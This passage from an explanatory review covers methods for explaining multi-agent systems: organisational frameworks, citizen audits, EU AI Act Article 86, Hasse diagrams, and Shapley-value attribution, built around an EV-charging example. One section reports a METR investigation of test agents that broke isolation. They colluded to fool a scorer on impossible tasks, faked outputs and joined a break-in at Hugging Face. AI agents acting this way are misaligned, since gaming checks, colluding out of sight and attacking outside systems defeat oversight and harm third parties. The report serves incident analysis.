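The 2025 framework explains individual agents. *Exploiting the MAOP Approach for Multi-Level Explainability of Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is not enough and extends the framework to whole systems by adding three other parts. The environment contains the shared resources that agents observe and use, the organisation consists of roles, norms and common goals, and interaction covers the connections between all these parts. In the paper's example, companies bid in electronic auctions for jobs on a building site. One company's agent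 takes on the role of bricklayer because the organisation's rules state that winning the auction for laying floors counts as taking on that role. The agent's beliefs and desires alone would not explain this.

Woodgate and colleagues suggest that explanations of an institution may differ in kind from explanations of an agent. The bricklayer seems to be an example, since the explanation depends on a rule about what counts as what. The street has no roles or norms, so its explanation would come from the environment and the interactions. Someone tracing the overload back would find twenty bookings, each based on an agent's reading of the slot counts, and would see that all twenty agents had read the same published figures, which were the common cause of the herding.

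How well this works depends on the choice of *ρ*. One option in the extension explains an agent's attention to an auction by saying that someone had created the auction. Applied to car charging, this option would tell a driver only that their car charged in slot 4 because slot 4 existed. Another option traces the actions that led to an event, which is more informative but requires matching logs from different machines whose clocks may not be synchronised. The extension is still a design with examples, and Yan and colleagues are working on the software and the domain level.

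### Systems that citizens can audit

Stein and Yazdanpanah (2023) argue in *Citizen-Centric Multiagent Systems* that ordinary people should be able to do more than receive explanations. They use "citizen" for anyone who uses an AI system or is directly affected by it. In the systems they propose, each citizen would have a personal agent like the car-charging one that Ramchurn and colleagues describe. Private data would stay on the citizen's own device or with a trusted third party. The agent could also run a home's heating and appliances when renewable energy is cheap.

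They want such systems to take account of citizens' preferences, act for their benefit, treat them fairly and be "citizen-auditable", meaning that people without technical knowledge can get explanations of decisions and use them to monitor and adjust the system within limits set by law. These explanations should also make clear what the AI system is for, so technical notes on one component's inputs and outputs would not be enough. A driver would therefore get some of the system-level information normally meant for operators.

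The street example shows why this would be hard to do. A driver can adjust only their own agent, which would not end the overloads, so drivers' feedback would have to reach whoever can change the shared rule or the published counts.

Privacy is another obstacle, because checking the complaint from account 20 means someone has to see the bookings of all twenty households. Stein and Yazdanpanah include third parties that anonymise and share data, mainly so that new agents can learn from other people's preferences. But on such a small street, a neighbour could match an anonymous booking to the car they saw charging that night. An independent auditor could instead examine the bookings and publish only the booking order and how often each position in it got an early slot. Stein and Yazdanpanah's paper sets out a research vision, which they discussed with representatives of 15 organisations in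 2022, and does not test a working system.

### The right to explanation in the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. Under the 2024 text, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* (2024), the right applies when a "deployer", usually an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The European Commission's *Article 86*, based on the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, places the right among the Act's remedies.

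The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026. Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, so the right formally applies already. However, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) delayed the requirements for Annex III systems by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the delay.

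Under the amended *Article 113*, the delay also covers the rules for classifying these systems as high-risk. Until December 2027, a company could therefore argue that none of its systems count as high-risk and that it has nothing to explain under Article 86. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

Article 86 would probably not help the street's drivers even after that date. Software that schedules private car charging does not obviously belong in any Annex III category. The closest is point 2, critical infrastructure, which includes safety components used in supplying electricity, but Article 86 excludes systems listed under that point.

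The wording is also hard to apply to a decision with no single decider, because it requires a decision "taken by the deployer". Nobody decided to put twenty cars in slot 4. Each agent booked for one household, and the Act does not treat people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers. If the company that runs the agents counted as the deployer, and the other conditions were met, it might have to explain each booking. Those agent-level explanations could still leave out why the bookings together caused an overload.

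The article would be more useful in the welfare scenario that Darius and colleagues describe, where agents adopt one another's judgments and the same person is repeatedly refused support. Annex III covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. Each refusal based on such a system would be a deployer's decision, so the person could ask each authority to explain its own. But no authority decided that the others should refuse too, so none would clearly have to explain the pattern. Under a generous reading of "main elements", each authority might have to reveal that it had relied on another agent's judgment. The person could then trace the refusals back to the first one, if the authorities had recorded where their information came from.

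*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for the right, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. The *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025), written by the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center for an Austrian ministry, already advises businesses on responding to requests for explanations. But a challenge like the one from the driver with account 20 depends on a comparison with other households, and Article 86 does not expressly give anyone a right to that comparison. The companies that build and run a decentralised system could agree in their contracts who has to provide it and who has to supply the records.

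## Explaining the system as a whole to operators and policymakers

An operator or policymaker who asks about a whole system usually wants to know what happened, what caused it and what would prevent it. An investigator can answer by putting the events in order, summarising the pattern, naming the mechanism that produced it, and then testing that mechanism by changing a rule.

A mistake in the first step can make the later steps wrong. If an investigator compared each charging agent's booking with the slot counts for the same day instead of the day before, the agents would seem to prefer crowded slots, when their rule is to prefer less crowded ones.

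### Putting events in order without a common clock

On the street, the booking dates show the order, but other systems have no common clock. For example, robots searching a collapsed building may each keep their own log, with clocks that drift apart and no contact between rooms. Robot 1's log shows that it finished task A before task C, but nobody can tell whether robot 2 finished task B before or after A.

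Logs like these give only a partial order of events. If X comes before Y and Y before Z, then X comes before Z, but for some pairs of events, no one can tell which came first. A Hasse diagram draws a partial order as arrows from earlier events to later ones, and leaves out any arrow that a longer chain of arrows already implies.

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng use these diagrams to summarise what a group of agents did. The agents have learned their behaviour by trial and error, and each acts on what it can observe nearby. The algorithm needs only a list of the tasks each agent completed, in order. Suppose robot 1 did A then C, robot 2 did B then C, and robot 3 did D alone. The algorithm starts with an empty "start" node and takes the lists one at a time:

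1. For robot 1, it adds a node for A and a node for C, both labelled "robot 1", with arrows from start to A and from A to C.
2. For robot 2, it adds a node for B and an arrow from start to B. C already has a node, so the algorithm adds "robot 2" to its label and draws an arrow from B to C.
3. For robot 3, it adds a node for D and an arrow from start to D.
4. It removes any arrow that a longer path makes redundant. There are none here. If a fourth robot had helped only with C, there would have been an arrow from start straight to C, and the algorithm would have removed it because the path through A already connects them.

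The finished diagram shows that robots 1 and 2 did C together, after both A and B. It doesn't show whether A or B came first, or when D happened. Eight of the 24 possible orders of the four tasks fit the diagram.

The researchers prove that any diagram built this way is correct, meaning that no path through it puts a robot's tasks in a different order from that robot's own list. They also prove that it is complete, meaning that each robot's whole list appears along at least one path. Completeness holds because the algorithm draws an arrow between every two consecutive tasks on a list, and later removes an arrow only if another path connects the same two tasks.

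The proof guarantees that the diagram matches the lists, but the lists themselves could be wrong. The method also assumes that robots sharing a task finish it at the same moment, and it treats two entries with the same name as one task. If all twenty agents on the street logged "booked slot 4", the diagram would wrongly show them completing one task together. An agent that booked slot 1, then slot 2, then slot 1 again would create a loop, which a Hasse diagram cannot contain. Including the household and the date in each task's name would solve both problems.

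### Answering "when", "why not" and "what" questions

An operator may ask a narrower question, such as "When do robots 1 and 2 do C?" To answer it, the method looks for tasks with no path to or from C. In the example, the only such task is D, which the method records in an "uncertainty dictionary" because it could have happened before or after C.

It then describes each node by a row of true-or-false features, such as "A is done", and counts uncertain features as true to avoid missing a possible condition. The standard Quine-McCluskey algorithm finds the shortest logical formula that separates the nodes where robots 1 and 2 do C from all the others. A template turns the formula into English, using "must" for certain features and "may" for uncertain ones. Here the answer would be that A and B must be done before robots 1 and 2 can do C, and D may need to be done too.

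To answer a "why not" question, the same procedure compares the situation the operator asks about with runs in which the robots completed the task. If the operator asks why robots 1 and 2 don't do C when only A is done, the answer is that B must be done first and D may need to be. For a "what" question, such as "What do the robots do after A?", the method lists the tasks directly after A as certain and the unordered tasks as possible. The answer is that they do C and may also do B and D.

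The evidence does not justify the word "must". Robot 1 may do A first only because A is on its way to C, in which case A would come first in every log even though C does not depend on it. The word "may" can also be unnecessary. The method relies on domain knowledge to choose the relevant features, so someone who knows that D has nothing to do with C can exclude D at the start.

### Summarising many runs

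A single diagram describes one run, but an operator often wants to know what the system usually does. This is easier to explain when one controller runs all the agents, as in the systems Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) studied in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They recorded the joint state of all the agents at each step, counted how often each state led to each other state, and charted the most probable path to show which agents did what and when.

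Boggess (2025), in *Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that combining agents' information carelessly can produce behaviour that never happened. This can occur when there is no joint record and summaries of each agent are put side by side. Suppose two robots make 100 runs together. Robot 1 fights a fire in 40 of them, and robot 2 fights it in 40 others. Each robot splits its remaining 60 runs equally between two other jobs. Firefighting is then each robot's most common job, so separate summaries would show both robots at the fire, although they were never there together.

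Hasse diagrams avoid this because each one comes from a real run. To summarise many runs, the 2025 method can report the most frequent diagram. But in the largest search-and-rescue test, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so none was more typical than the others. The number of arrows took only six different values across these diagrams, which shows some regularity, but two diagrams can have the same number of arrows and little else in common. An operator might learn more from a statement that holds in every run, such as "C always comes after A".

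Another approach is to look for group patterns with familiar names. Shawon, Liu and Siddiqua (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, displayed the recent decisions of agents playing the video game StarCraft II, along with the features that influenced those decisions. This helped reveal patterns such as "focus fire", in which several units attack the same target. Such a name is quick to understand, but it can suggest a plan where none exists. Units that each attack the weakest enemy nearby would also focus their fire, without any shared plan.

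Explaining the street's bookings requires no special method, because one sentence describes them: all twenty cars charge in the same slot every night from day 1.

### How well the diagrams work

The researchers tested their method in four simulated grid worlds, where agents rescued victims and fought fires, collected food, moved goods around a warehouse, or opened doors for one another. The table gives the results for the largest version of each world.

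| Test | Agents | Tasks | Nodes per diagram | Certain features in "when" answers | Uncertain features in "when" answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 9 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 2 |
| Foraging | 9 | 9 | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Warehouse | 4 | 19 | 20 | 0 | 153 |
| Pressure plate (doors) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 3 |

For comparison, the researchers adapted a single-agent method, which drew a separate graph for each agent. Together, those graphs had between 265 and 1,274 nodes. They covered 100 runs, while each diagram covered one, so the contrast is smaller than it looks.

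The method stopped being useful in the warehouse, where the robots worked so independently that the order of their tasks was almost never clear. The "when" answers contained 153 uncertain features and no certain ones. They accurately reflected the uncertainty, but an operator could do little with them.

The method took under a second to process 100 runs and under a second to answer questions. In the worst case, each extra feature roughly triples the work of answering a "when" question, so someone would need to narrow down the features first in a large system. The agents in the table acted separately but had trained with shared information. Agents trained independently did not learn well in the larger foraging and warehouse worlds, so the researchers tested them in smaller versions of those two.

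Two user studies compared the Hasse method with the single-agent method, which uses separate graphs. Every participant used both methods, in varying order. In the first study, 20 people read summaries and answered six questions per method, such as whether one task always had to come before another. They got an average of 4.25 right with the Hasse method, which presented each diagram as a table and a list of rules, and 3.1 with the single-agent method. On seven rating scales, including satisfaction and trust, they rated the Hasse method significantly higher only for completeness.

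In the second study, 21 people used explanations to predict what a group of robots would do, answering two questions of each type per method. They did better with the new method on all three question types, with effect sizes between 2.16 and 2.96 (0.8 usually counts as large). They also rated the new method higher on all seven scales and did not take longer to answer.

These results are impressive for such small studies, but the comparison in the second study favoured the new method. At least some of the questions offered "Maybe" as an answer, and participants who read the older explanations had little reason to choose it because those explanations listed only conditions that were certain. The studies therefore support telling people which parts of the order are unknown, but they don't show that Hasse diagrams are the best way to do so. The participants were also mostly in their twenties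 and recruited through university mailing lists, and none of them had to run a real system.

### Naming the mechanism

A sequence and a summary describe what happened. To explain why, the investigator has to name the mechanism, meaning the parts of the system that together produced the pattern. On the street, those parts are one shared signal (the slot counts), one rule (switch to the least crowded slot) and one delay (the counts are a day old).

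Each part is necessary. Without the counts, the agents could have kept their day 0 slots and avoided the overload. If they had followed the same rule but booked one at a time, with up-to-date counts for the coming night, the first would have taken slot 1, the second slot 2, and so on until each slot held five cars. A different rule might also have prevented the overload.

Darius and colleagues describe emergent behaviour of this kind as a loop in which the agents and the system shape each other's behaviour. The system's stability depends on whether the feedback encourages or discourages what the agents are already doing. In the earlier trading scenario, rising prices attract more buyers, so the feedback encourages buying and the market becomes unstable. On the street, cars avoid a crowded slot, which would normally stabilise the system, but they all respond at once to old information and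 overcorrect each time.

One way to support a proposed mechanism is to simulate it and check whether the same pattern appears. *An Adaptive, Data-Integrated Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Explainable and Contestable Policy Design* (2025) describes this as the standard form of explanation in generative social science, which models societies as many interacting agents. But different mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The load on the transformer would also alternate between slots 1 and 2 if a hidden timer sent every car to slot 1 on even days and slot 2 on odd days. A simulation of the timer would match the records from day 2 onwards just as well. The grid company could tell the two mechanisms apart by no longer publishing the counts. The alternation would continue if the timer were causing it, whereas agents following the original rule would have nothing to react to.

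### Changing a rule

Suppose each agent always moves to the least crowded slot, and a regulator is considering a rule that would make it move there with a probability of 0.25 and otherwise stay where it is.

On day 0, slot 4 holds two cars and the other slots hold eighteen. On average a quarter of the eighteen move, so the expected number in slot 4 on day 1 is 2 + 18 × 0.25 = 6.5 cars, which is within the limit of eight. But the number that move varies from night to night, and slot 4 overloads if at least seven do. The chance of this is about 14%, calculated with the binomial formula, which gives the probability of each possible number of moves. The other slots can't overload, since they only lose cars. When slot 4 overloads, it is usually by one or two cars instead of twelve.

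That apparent large improvement comes from only one night. If the street starts with five cars in each slot, the tie sends the movers to slot 1, which then averages 8.75 cars and overloads the transformer 54% of the time. Over many nights, the emptiest slot usually holds two or three cars, and the transformer overloads on roughly one night in five, slightly more often than if every agent had picked a slot at random. A regulator who saw only the first night's figure would probably choose the wrong rule.

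The regulator could also try a lower probability. At 0.1, the chance of an overload falls to about 0.1% when starting from the day 0 counts and 6% when starting from an even split, although crowded slots take longer to empty. The main benefit of simulations for policymakers is that they can compare untried rules over any number of nights without risking a real transformer. People who disagree with the result can change an assumption and run the model again.

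The answers can be wrong if the model's assumptions are wrong. The 14% figure, for example, assumes that the agents make their random choices independently. If the software company used the date as the starting point for every agent's random number generator, all the agents would make the same choice. Slot 4 would still average 6.5 cars, but it would hold twenty on a quarter of nights and two on the rest. A model that reported only the average would not show this difference.

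An assumption can also be wrong about the world outside the agents. Hirth's simulations, discussed earlier, showed how much assuming fixed prices can exaggerate the local peak. A policymaker who relied on that assumption might restrict smart charging to solve a problem much smaller than predicted. The assumptions worth checking against real data first are therefore those that would change the recommendation if they were wrong.

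After these steps, the grid company could receive a short report: "All twenty agents react to the same day-old counts, so they move together. Withholding the counts should stop this. Asking agents to switch less often would help, but with a switching probability of 0.25 we would still expect an overload about one night in five."

### Causal histories and shared intentions

The report to the grid company does not mention a shared aim, because the charging agents are an aggregate and have none. An explanation of a group that does have a shared aim would be worse if it left that aim out.

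Knobe and Malle distinguish two ways to explain why a woman punished her son. "Because he broke the window" gives her reason, which she could have had in mind when she decided. "Because she is a tyrant" gives a factor in the causal history of her reason. She would not have thought, "I am a tyrant, therefore I should punish my son."

A group's behaviour can also be explained by intention or by causal history. If a team of delivery drones divides up a city so that every parcel arrives by noon, the shared aim explains why one drone flies past a nearby address assigned to another. An explanation by shared intention fits when the members have a common goal and adjust what they do to help achieve it. One test is what they would do if someone else had already achieved the goal. The drones would stop, but the charging agents would keep booking the slot that had been least crowded, whatever happened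 to the transformer, so only a causal history fits them.

The two also answer different questions about the same group. The drones' aim explains their routes, but a policymaker may want to know why they had that aim. The answer might be that their owner pays a penalty for late parcels.

Readers may infer an intention even if the explanation doesn't mention one, especially after something has gone wrong. *The Group Knobe Effect* reports experiments in which people's willingness to attribute an intention to a group depended on whether a side effect was good or bad. People were also more willing to blame groups for bad side effects than to praise them for good ones. An explanation of the overload should therefore say explicitly that the agents had no common plan.

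### How METR explained the conduct of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to communicate, and many of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a test that requires them to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents the results.

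The investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. They also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the reasoning the agents wrote down as they worked. To check the transcripts for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and searched for the action that produced each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely source for six more.

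The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so to put events in order, the investigators found moments when an agent happened to see the real time and estimated the times in between. When they hid a known time and tried to recover it, the median error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. Tracing who wrote and read each message also helps, because a message must be written before anyone can read it. At least 96 transcripts contained outputs that agents had faked, apparently as small tests, so the records were not entirely reliable.

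They trace the attack on Hugging Face to the test itself, whose creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some noticed other agents' activity in a software store they all used. The agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject an obvious cheat, so they worked together to find a way to fool it, and this work led to the attack.

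To find out why agents joined the attack, the investigators used AI agents to analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each of the 100 could have several motives.

| Apparent motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
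| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Learning about the scorer seemed to be the main motive for about 60% of them, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues had no time to inspect the classifications in detail, and they consider these two motives hard to separate. The AI agents that did the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. They made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and might have been deceptive without the investigators noticing. The figure of 97 is still good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread, but the 60% is a rough estimate.

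A short summary of the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) also gives learning about the scorer as the most common reason, but omits the warning about the classifications. Policymakers often read only the summary, so it should include how certain the main finding is.

Unlike the charging agents, these agents had shared aims. They divided up the work, asked one another for permission and wrote about helping "the collective". Some put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. One agent sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active, but calculating its share of responsibility would take a separate method, such as the Shapley value. An explanation by shared intention therefore fits much of what happened on the board, but it fits individual decisions to join the attack less well, since only 21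 of the 100 agents gave helping others as a motive.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigations like this should examine what "motives" drove the behaviour and how training and deployment gave rise to them. This means explaining both the agents' reasons and the causal history of those reasons. The investigation explained the reasons fairly fully. It also covered part of their history, including the impossible tasks and the test conditions, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

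The investigators also could not test their explanation by changing a rule, such as giving the same model only solvable tasks to see whether the agents still looked for ways to cheat. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had deactivated after the incident, and the investigators had no access to it. The impossible tasks are a plausible cause, and the agents' own reasoning supports this, but nobody has shown that the attack would not have happened with solvable tasks.

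## Tracing the outcome back to particular agents and actions

METR could count the assignments that one agent sent, but could not tell from the count how much difference that agent made to the attack. Attribution is an attempt to measure that difference by dividing an outcome among the agents, actions or moments that produced it. It links the two levels of explanation because the shares add up to the outcome of the whole system, and each share belongs to a particular agent, whose reasons someone can then examine. In the street example, the outcome to divide is the twelve cars over the transformer's limit on day 1.

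### The "but for" test

A common test of whether an action caused an outcome is whether the outcome would have happened without it. If one of the twenty cars had not charged in slot 4 on day 1, the other nineteen would still have overloaded the transformer. The same is true of every car, so by this test no agent caused the overload, even though it came entirely from their cars.

The test works better if we ask how large the overload was. Removing any one car would have left eleven cars over the limit instead of twelve, so each agent made a difference of one. But the twenty differences add up to 20, and only twelve cars were over the limit. The total is too high because the test removes each car from a slot that the other nineteen have already overfilled, so it doesn't account for the room the slot had for the first eight.

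### Dividing the overload with Shapley values

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley published a solution to this kind of problem in 1953. If the cars join slot 4 one at a time, in random order, we can credit each car with whatever its arrival adds to the overload. The first eight cars add nothing, and the other twelve add one each. A car's Shapley value is the average of what it adds over all possible orders. Each car is equally likely to have any of the twenty places in the order, and it adds one car to the overload in twelve of them, so its share is 12/20 = 0.6. The twenty shares add up to 12, which is the total overload.

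The general formula for agent *i* is:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

Here *n* is the number of agents, *S* is a group that does not include *i*, |*S*| is its size, and *v*(*S*) is the outcome when only that group takes part. The sum runs over every such group. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to the outcome by joining them.

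Shapley proved that only this method meets four conditions:

- **Efficiency:** the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- **Symmetry:** two agents that would add the same amount to every group get equal shares.
- **Null player:** an agent that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if an outcome is the sum of two others, such as the overloads on two nights, an agent's share of it is the sum of its shares of the two.

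The "but for" differences fail the efficiency condition because they add up to 20. Additivity is probably the hardest of the four conditions to defend as fair, but it is convenient because an investigator can work out each night separately and add the results.

The shares also depend on how we measure the outcome. If we only ask whether the transformer went over its limit, the ninth car in each order accounts for the whole overload. Each car is ninth in a twentieth of the orders, so each gets 0.05 of the overload.

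### What the agent would have done instead

The share of 0.6 comes from comparing a car in slot 4 with no car at all, which is a strange comparison because the car had to charge at some point. We could instead ask what would have happened if the car had stayed in the slot it used on day 0.

Two cars were already in slot 4 on day 0, so for them the alternative is the same as what happened, and their share is zero. The other eighteen moved there, but slot 4 had room for only six more, so in any order of arrival the last twelve put it over the limit. Each of the eighteen therefore gets a share of 12/18, or about 0.667.

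A third possibility is to compare the night with an even split of five cars per slot. Five cars would then belong in slot 4 and get zero, while the other fifteen would get 0.8 each. Someone would have to choose the five, and the records give no basis for doing so.

All these sets of shares add up to 12 and meet Shapley's conditions. They differ because each set uses a different alternative for comparison, so an investigator has to choose the alternative before calculating the shares.

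The choice of alternative can matter a lot, as in the earlier example of the ninth car in slot 1, whose agent had lost its slot assignment in an update. If the alternative is an absent car, each of the nine cars gets an equal share of the overload, about 0.11. If the alternative is that each car uses its assigned slot, the ninth car gets all of it. The second answer is more useful to an operator who wants to find the fault, while the first might help a grid company that wants to charge everyone for the space they use.

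### The cost of an exact answer

An exact calculation generally needs the outcome for every possible group of actions, and twenty actions form 2^20, or 1,048,576, groups. In the street example, the cars are interchangeable, which allows a shortcut. Without it, the calculation for the eighty bookings from day 1 to day 4 would need outcomes for about 1.2 × 10^24 groups, far too many to simulate.

The usual solution is Monte Carlo sampling, which estimates an average from random examples. The investigator puts the agents in a random order, starts with all of them taking their alternative actions, then switches them to their real actions one at a time and records how much each switch changes the outcome. Averaging each agent's changes over many random orders gives an estimate of its share. On the street, the estimate for one car would typically be off by about 0.05 after 100 orders and about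 0.015 after 1,000.

### Explaining crashes in simulated societies

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) used this approach to investigate when sudden crises among language-model agents began, which agents drove them and what kinds of behaviour contributed to them.

Their method measures risk at every step of a simulation, and a crisis begins when the risk first passes a threshold set by experts. Every action up to that point is a separate participant in the Shapley calculation. To find the outcome for a group of actions, the researchers rerun the simulation with those actions unchanged and all others replaced by "safe" actions, also chosen by experts. They then subtract the risk that remains when every action is safe.

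| Simulation | Agents | Average steps | Safe action | Risk measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EconAgent, an economy | 10 | 33.8 | Work, and consume at a rate of 80% | Volatility of inflation |
| TwinMarket, a stock market | 10 | 27.2 | Hold all shares | Volatility of a market index |
| SocialNetwork, a social platform | 20 | 20.6 | Neither post nor react | Variance of the agents' beliefs |

For the first two simulations, the researchers predict that inflation or the market's return will be the same as in the previous step, and square the error. The risk is a running average of these squared errors, with a weight of 6% on the newest squared error and 94% on the previous average.

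Once each action has a score, the researchers add up the scores by step, by agent and by type of behaviour to show how much each contributed. An average run of the economy contains about 338 actions, so 1,000 random orderings of them require about 338,000 reruns.

To check that 1,000 orders were enough, they compared estimates with exact values in small versions of the economy and the market, with four agents and five steps. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of scores are in the same proportions, was between 0.991 and 0.999. This is a good result, but there can be sizeable errors even when the similarity is high. The first two sets of shares for the street have a similarity of 0.95, although the shares of two of the agents are completely different. The check also covered only twenty actions, while the full simulations had hundreds.

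The researchers ran each simulation with five language models and analysed five crises for each combination. The table gives the range of the five models' averages.

| Measure | Economy | Market | Social network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between the build-up of most of the risk and the crisis, as a fraction of the run | 0.46–0.79 | 0.03–0.22 | 0.00–0.02 |
| Concentration of risk among agents | 0.46–0.61 | 0.43–0.51 | 0.33–0.40 |
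| Correlation between an agent's contribution and its instability | 0.68–0.85 | 0.51–0.81 | −0.13–0.65 |
| Synchronisation of agents | 0.37–0.60 | 0.25–0.35 | 0.42–0.73 |
| Concentration of risk among behaviours | 0.51–0.74 | 0.57–0.75 | 0.62–0.65 |

The clearest finding is that most of the risk in the simulated economy built up long before the crisis, whereas in the other two simulations it built up almost immediately before. An operator of a system like this economy might therefore have time to intervene, but would have to look well before the crisis to find its origins.

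Tang and colleagues also conclude that a small subset of agents usually drives a crisis, but their figures support this only weakly. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is zero when all agents contribute equally. Ten agents would score 0.5 if five shared all the risk equally and the other five contributed nothing. The social network's scores correspond to twelve or thirteen equal contributors out of twenty, which is too many to call a small subset, although some agents clearly mattered more than others.

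The evidence that agents raise and lower the risk together is also mixed. The synchronisation score is 1 if all agents push the risk in the same direction and 0 if they cancel out. Ten agents pushing equally hard in random directions would score about 0.25 on average, and higher if some pushed harder than others. The market's scores are therefore close to what chance would produce, but the social network's are well above it. The link between risk and instability is partly arithmetic, because a single large action increases both an agent's total contribution and the variation in its scores.

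Risk is more concentrated among behaviours. However, the method adds up the scores for each type of behaviour without dividing by how often it occurred, so a common behaviour can have a high total even if each instance is fairly harmless.

### Testing the scores

If the scores are right, replacing the highest-scoring actions with safe ones should reduce the risk. Tang and colleagues tested this by replacing the top three and the top ten actions. They compared their scores with random ones, with two methods that asked a language model to score the actions, and with *AgenTracer*, which uses replays and deliberately inserted faults to train a model that traces failures.

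The Shapley scores gave the largest reduction in 24 of the 30 comparisons, and *AgenTracer* did in the other six. In the market run on GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten actions cut the risk by 60% with Shapley scores and 22% with *AgenTracer*. In the market and the social network, the methods that asked a language model did about as well as random scores. One of the 24 wins may not be real. The top-three results for two models in the market are identical to two decimal places for all five methods, probably because of a copying error.

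The comparison somewhat favours the Shapley scores because it uses the same risk measure and safe actions that produced them. Even so, replacing the top three actions in the economy run on Qwen-Plus increased the risk by 32%. A Shapley value is an average over many combinations of actions, so it does not predict the effect of changing a few actions and leaving the rest alone. In the street example, each car has a share of 0.6, so the shares of three cars add up to 1.8, but removing three cars would cut the overload by three.

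Another problem is that the reruns repeat the unchanged actions exactly, even if the agents would have reacted differently to the new situation. If one of the street's agents had stayed in slot 1 on day 1, all twenty would have booked slot 2 on day 2, but the rerun would still send the others to slot 1. The scores therefore measure the effect of a fixed list of actions, which is not quite the same as the effect of agents that respond to one another.

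### Measuring emergence with MACIE

*MACIE* applies Shapley values to whole agents instead of single actions and allows for these reactions. It fits a statistical model to records of the agents' behaviour, then uses the model to estimate what would have happened if one agent had acted at random and the others had responded. The estimates are only as good as the model, which explained 71% of the variation in the data on average.

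The tests covered four small tasks with two or three agents each. Seven of the ten agents had negative scores, meaning that an agent acting at random would have done better. In a hunting task, for example, replacing one of the two predators with one acting at random raised the outcome from 0 to 8.33. The method estimated Shapley values by sampling 12 to 15 groups of agents. An exact calculation would have been easier, because two agents form only four groups and three form eight.

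The more ambitious claim is that *MACIE* can measure emergence. Its Synergy Index compares the team's outcome with the sum of what each agent achieves when it is the only one not acting at random:

Synergy Index = (team outcome − sum of solo outcomes) / (the larger of those two numbers)

A positive index is supposed to mean that the team did better than the sum of its members. The highest score was 0.461, in a task where three agents had to spread out without colliding, and the paper concludes that the team did 46% better. But the outcomes in this task are negative penalties, and dividing by a negative number reverses the sign of the index. The team's average outcome was −73.4. By the formula, an index of 0.461 means the solo outcomes added up to about −50.3, so the team did 46% worse. The same applies to the only other positive result, 0.335 in the traffic-light task.

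The index can also indicate an interaction where there is none. Suppose three agents have no effect on an outcome that is always 10. Their solo outcomes add up to 30, so the index is (10 − 30)/30, or about −0.67, which suggests serious interference. The error arises because the sum counts the same background outcome three times. Subtracting the outcome with no active agents from each outcome would fix this.

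In the street example, the index depends on how we measure the outcome. If we count cars over the limit, the team outcome is 12 and each car alone scores zero, so the index is 1, its highest value for positive outcomes. If we count all the cars in slot 4, the team scores 20 and the solo outcomes add up to 20, so the index is 0. If we treat cars over the limit as a penalty of −12, the formula divides by zero.

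Even the score of 1 would not show that the overload was emergent in an interesting sense. Twenty strangers in a lift built for eight would get the same score. The index detects outcomes that differ from the sum of the agents' individual effects, and any fixed limit can produce those. *MACIE* has a separate measure of synergy between pairs of agents. For the overload, it is zero for every pair, because removing two cars cuts the excess by two, which equals the sum of the cuts from removing each car alone.

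### Asking a language model to name the culprit

Computing Shapley values requires many reruns, which may be impractical or impossible for agents that use real tools and websites. An alternative that avoids reruns is to give a language model the log of a failed run and ask it which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step.

Who&When, a benchmark released in 2025, tests how well methods can trace a failure to the agent and step responsible. It contains 184 logs from teams of language-model agents, with 126 from teams assembled by an algorithm and 58 from a team designed by hand. Experts marked the agent and step at fault in each log. The step at fault is the earliest one whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

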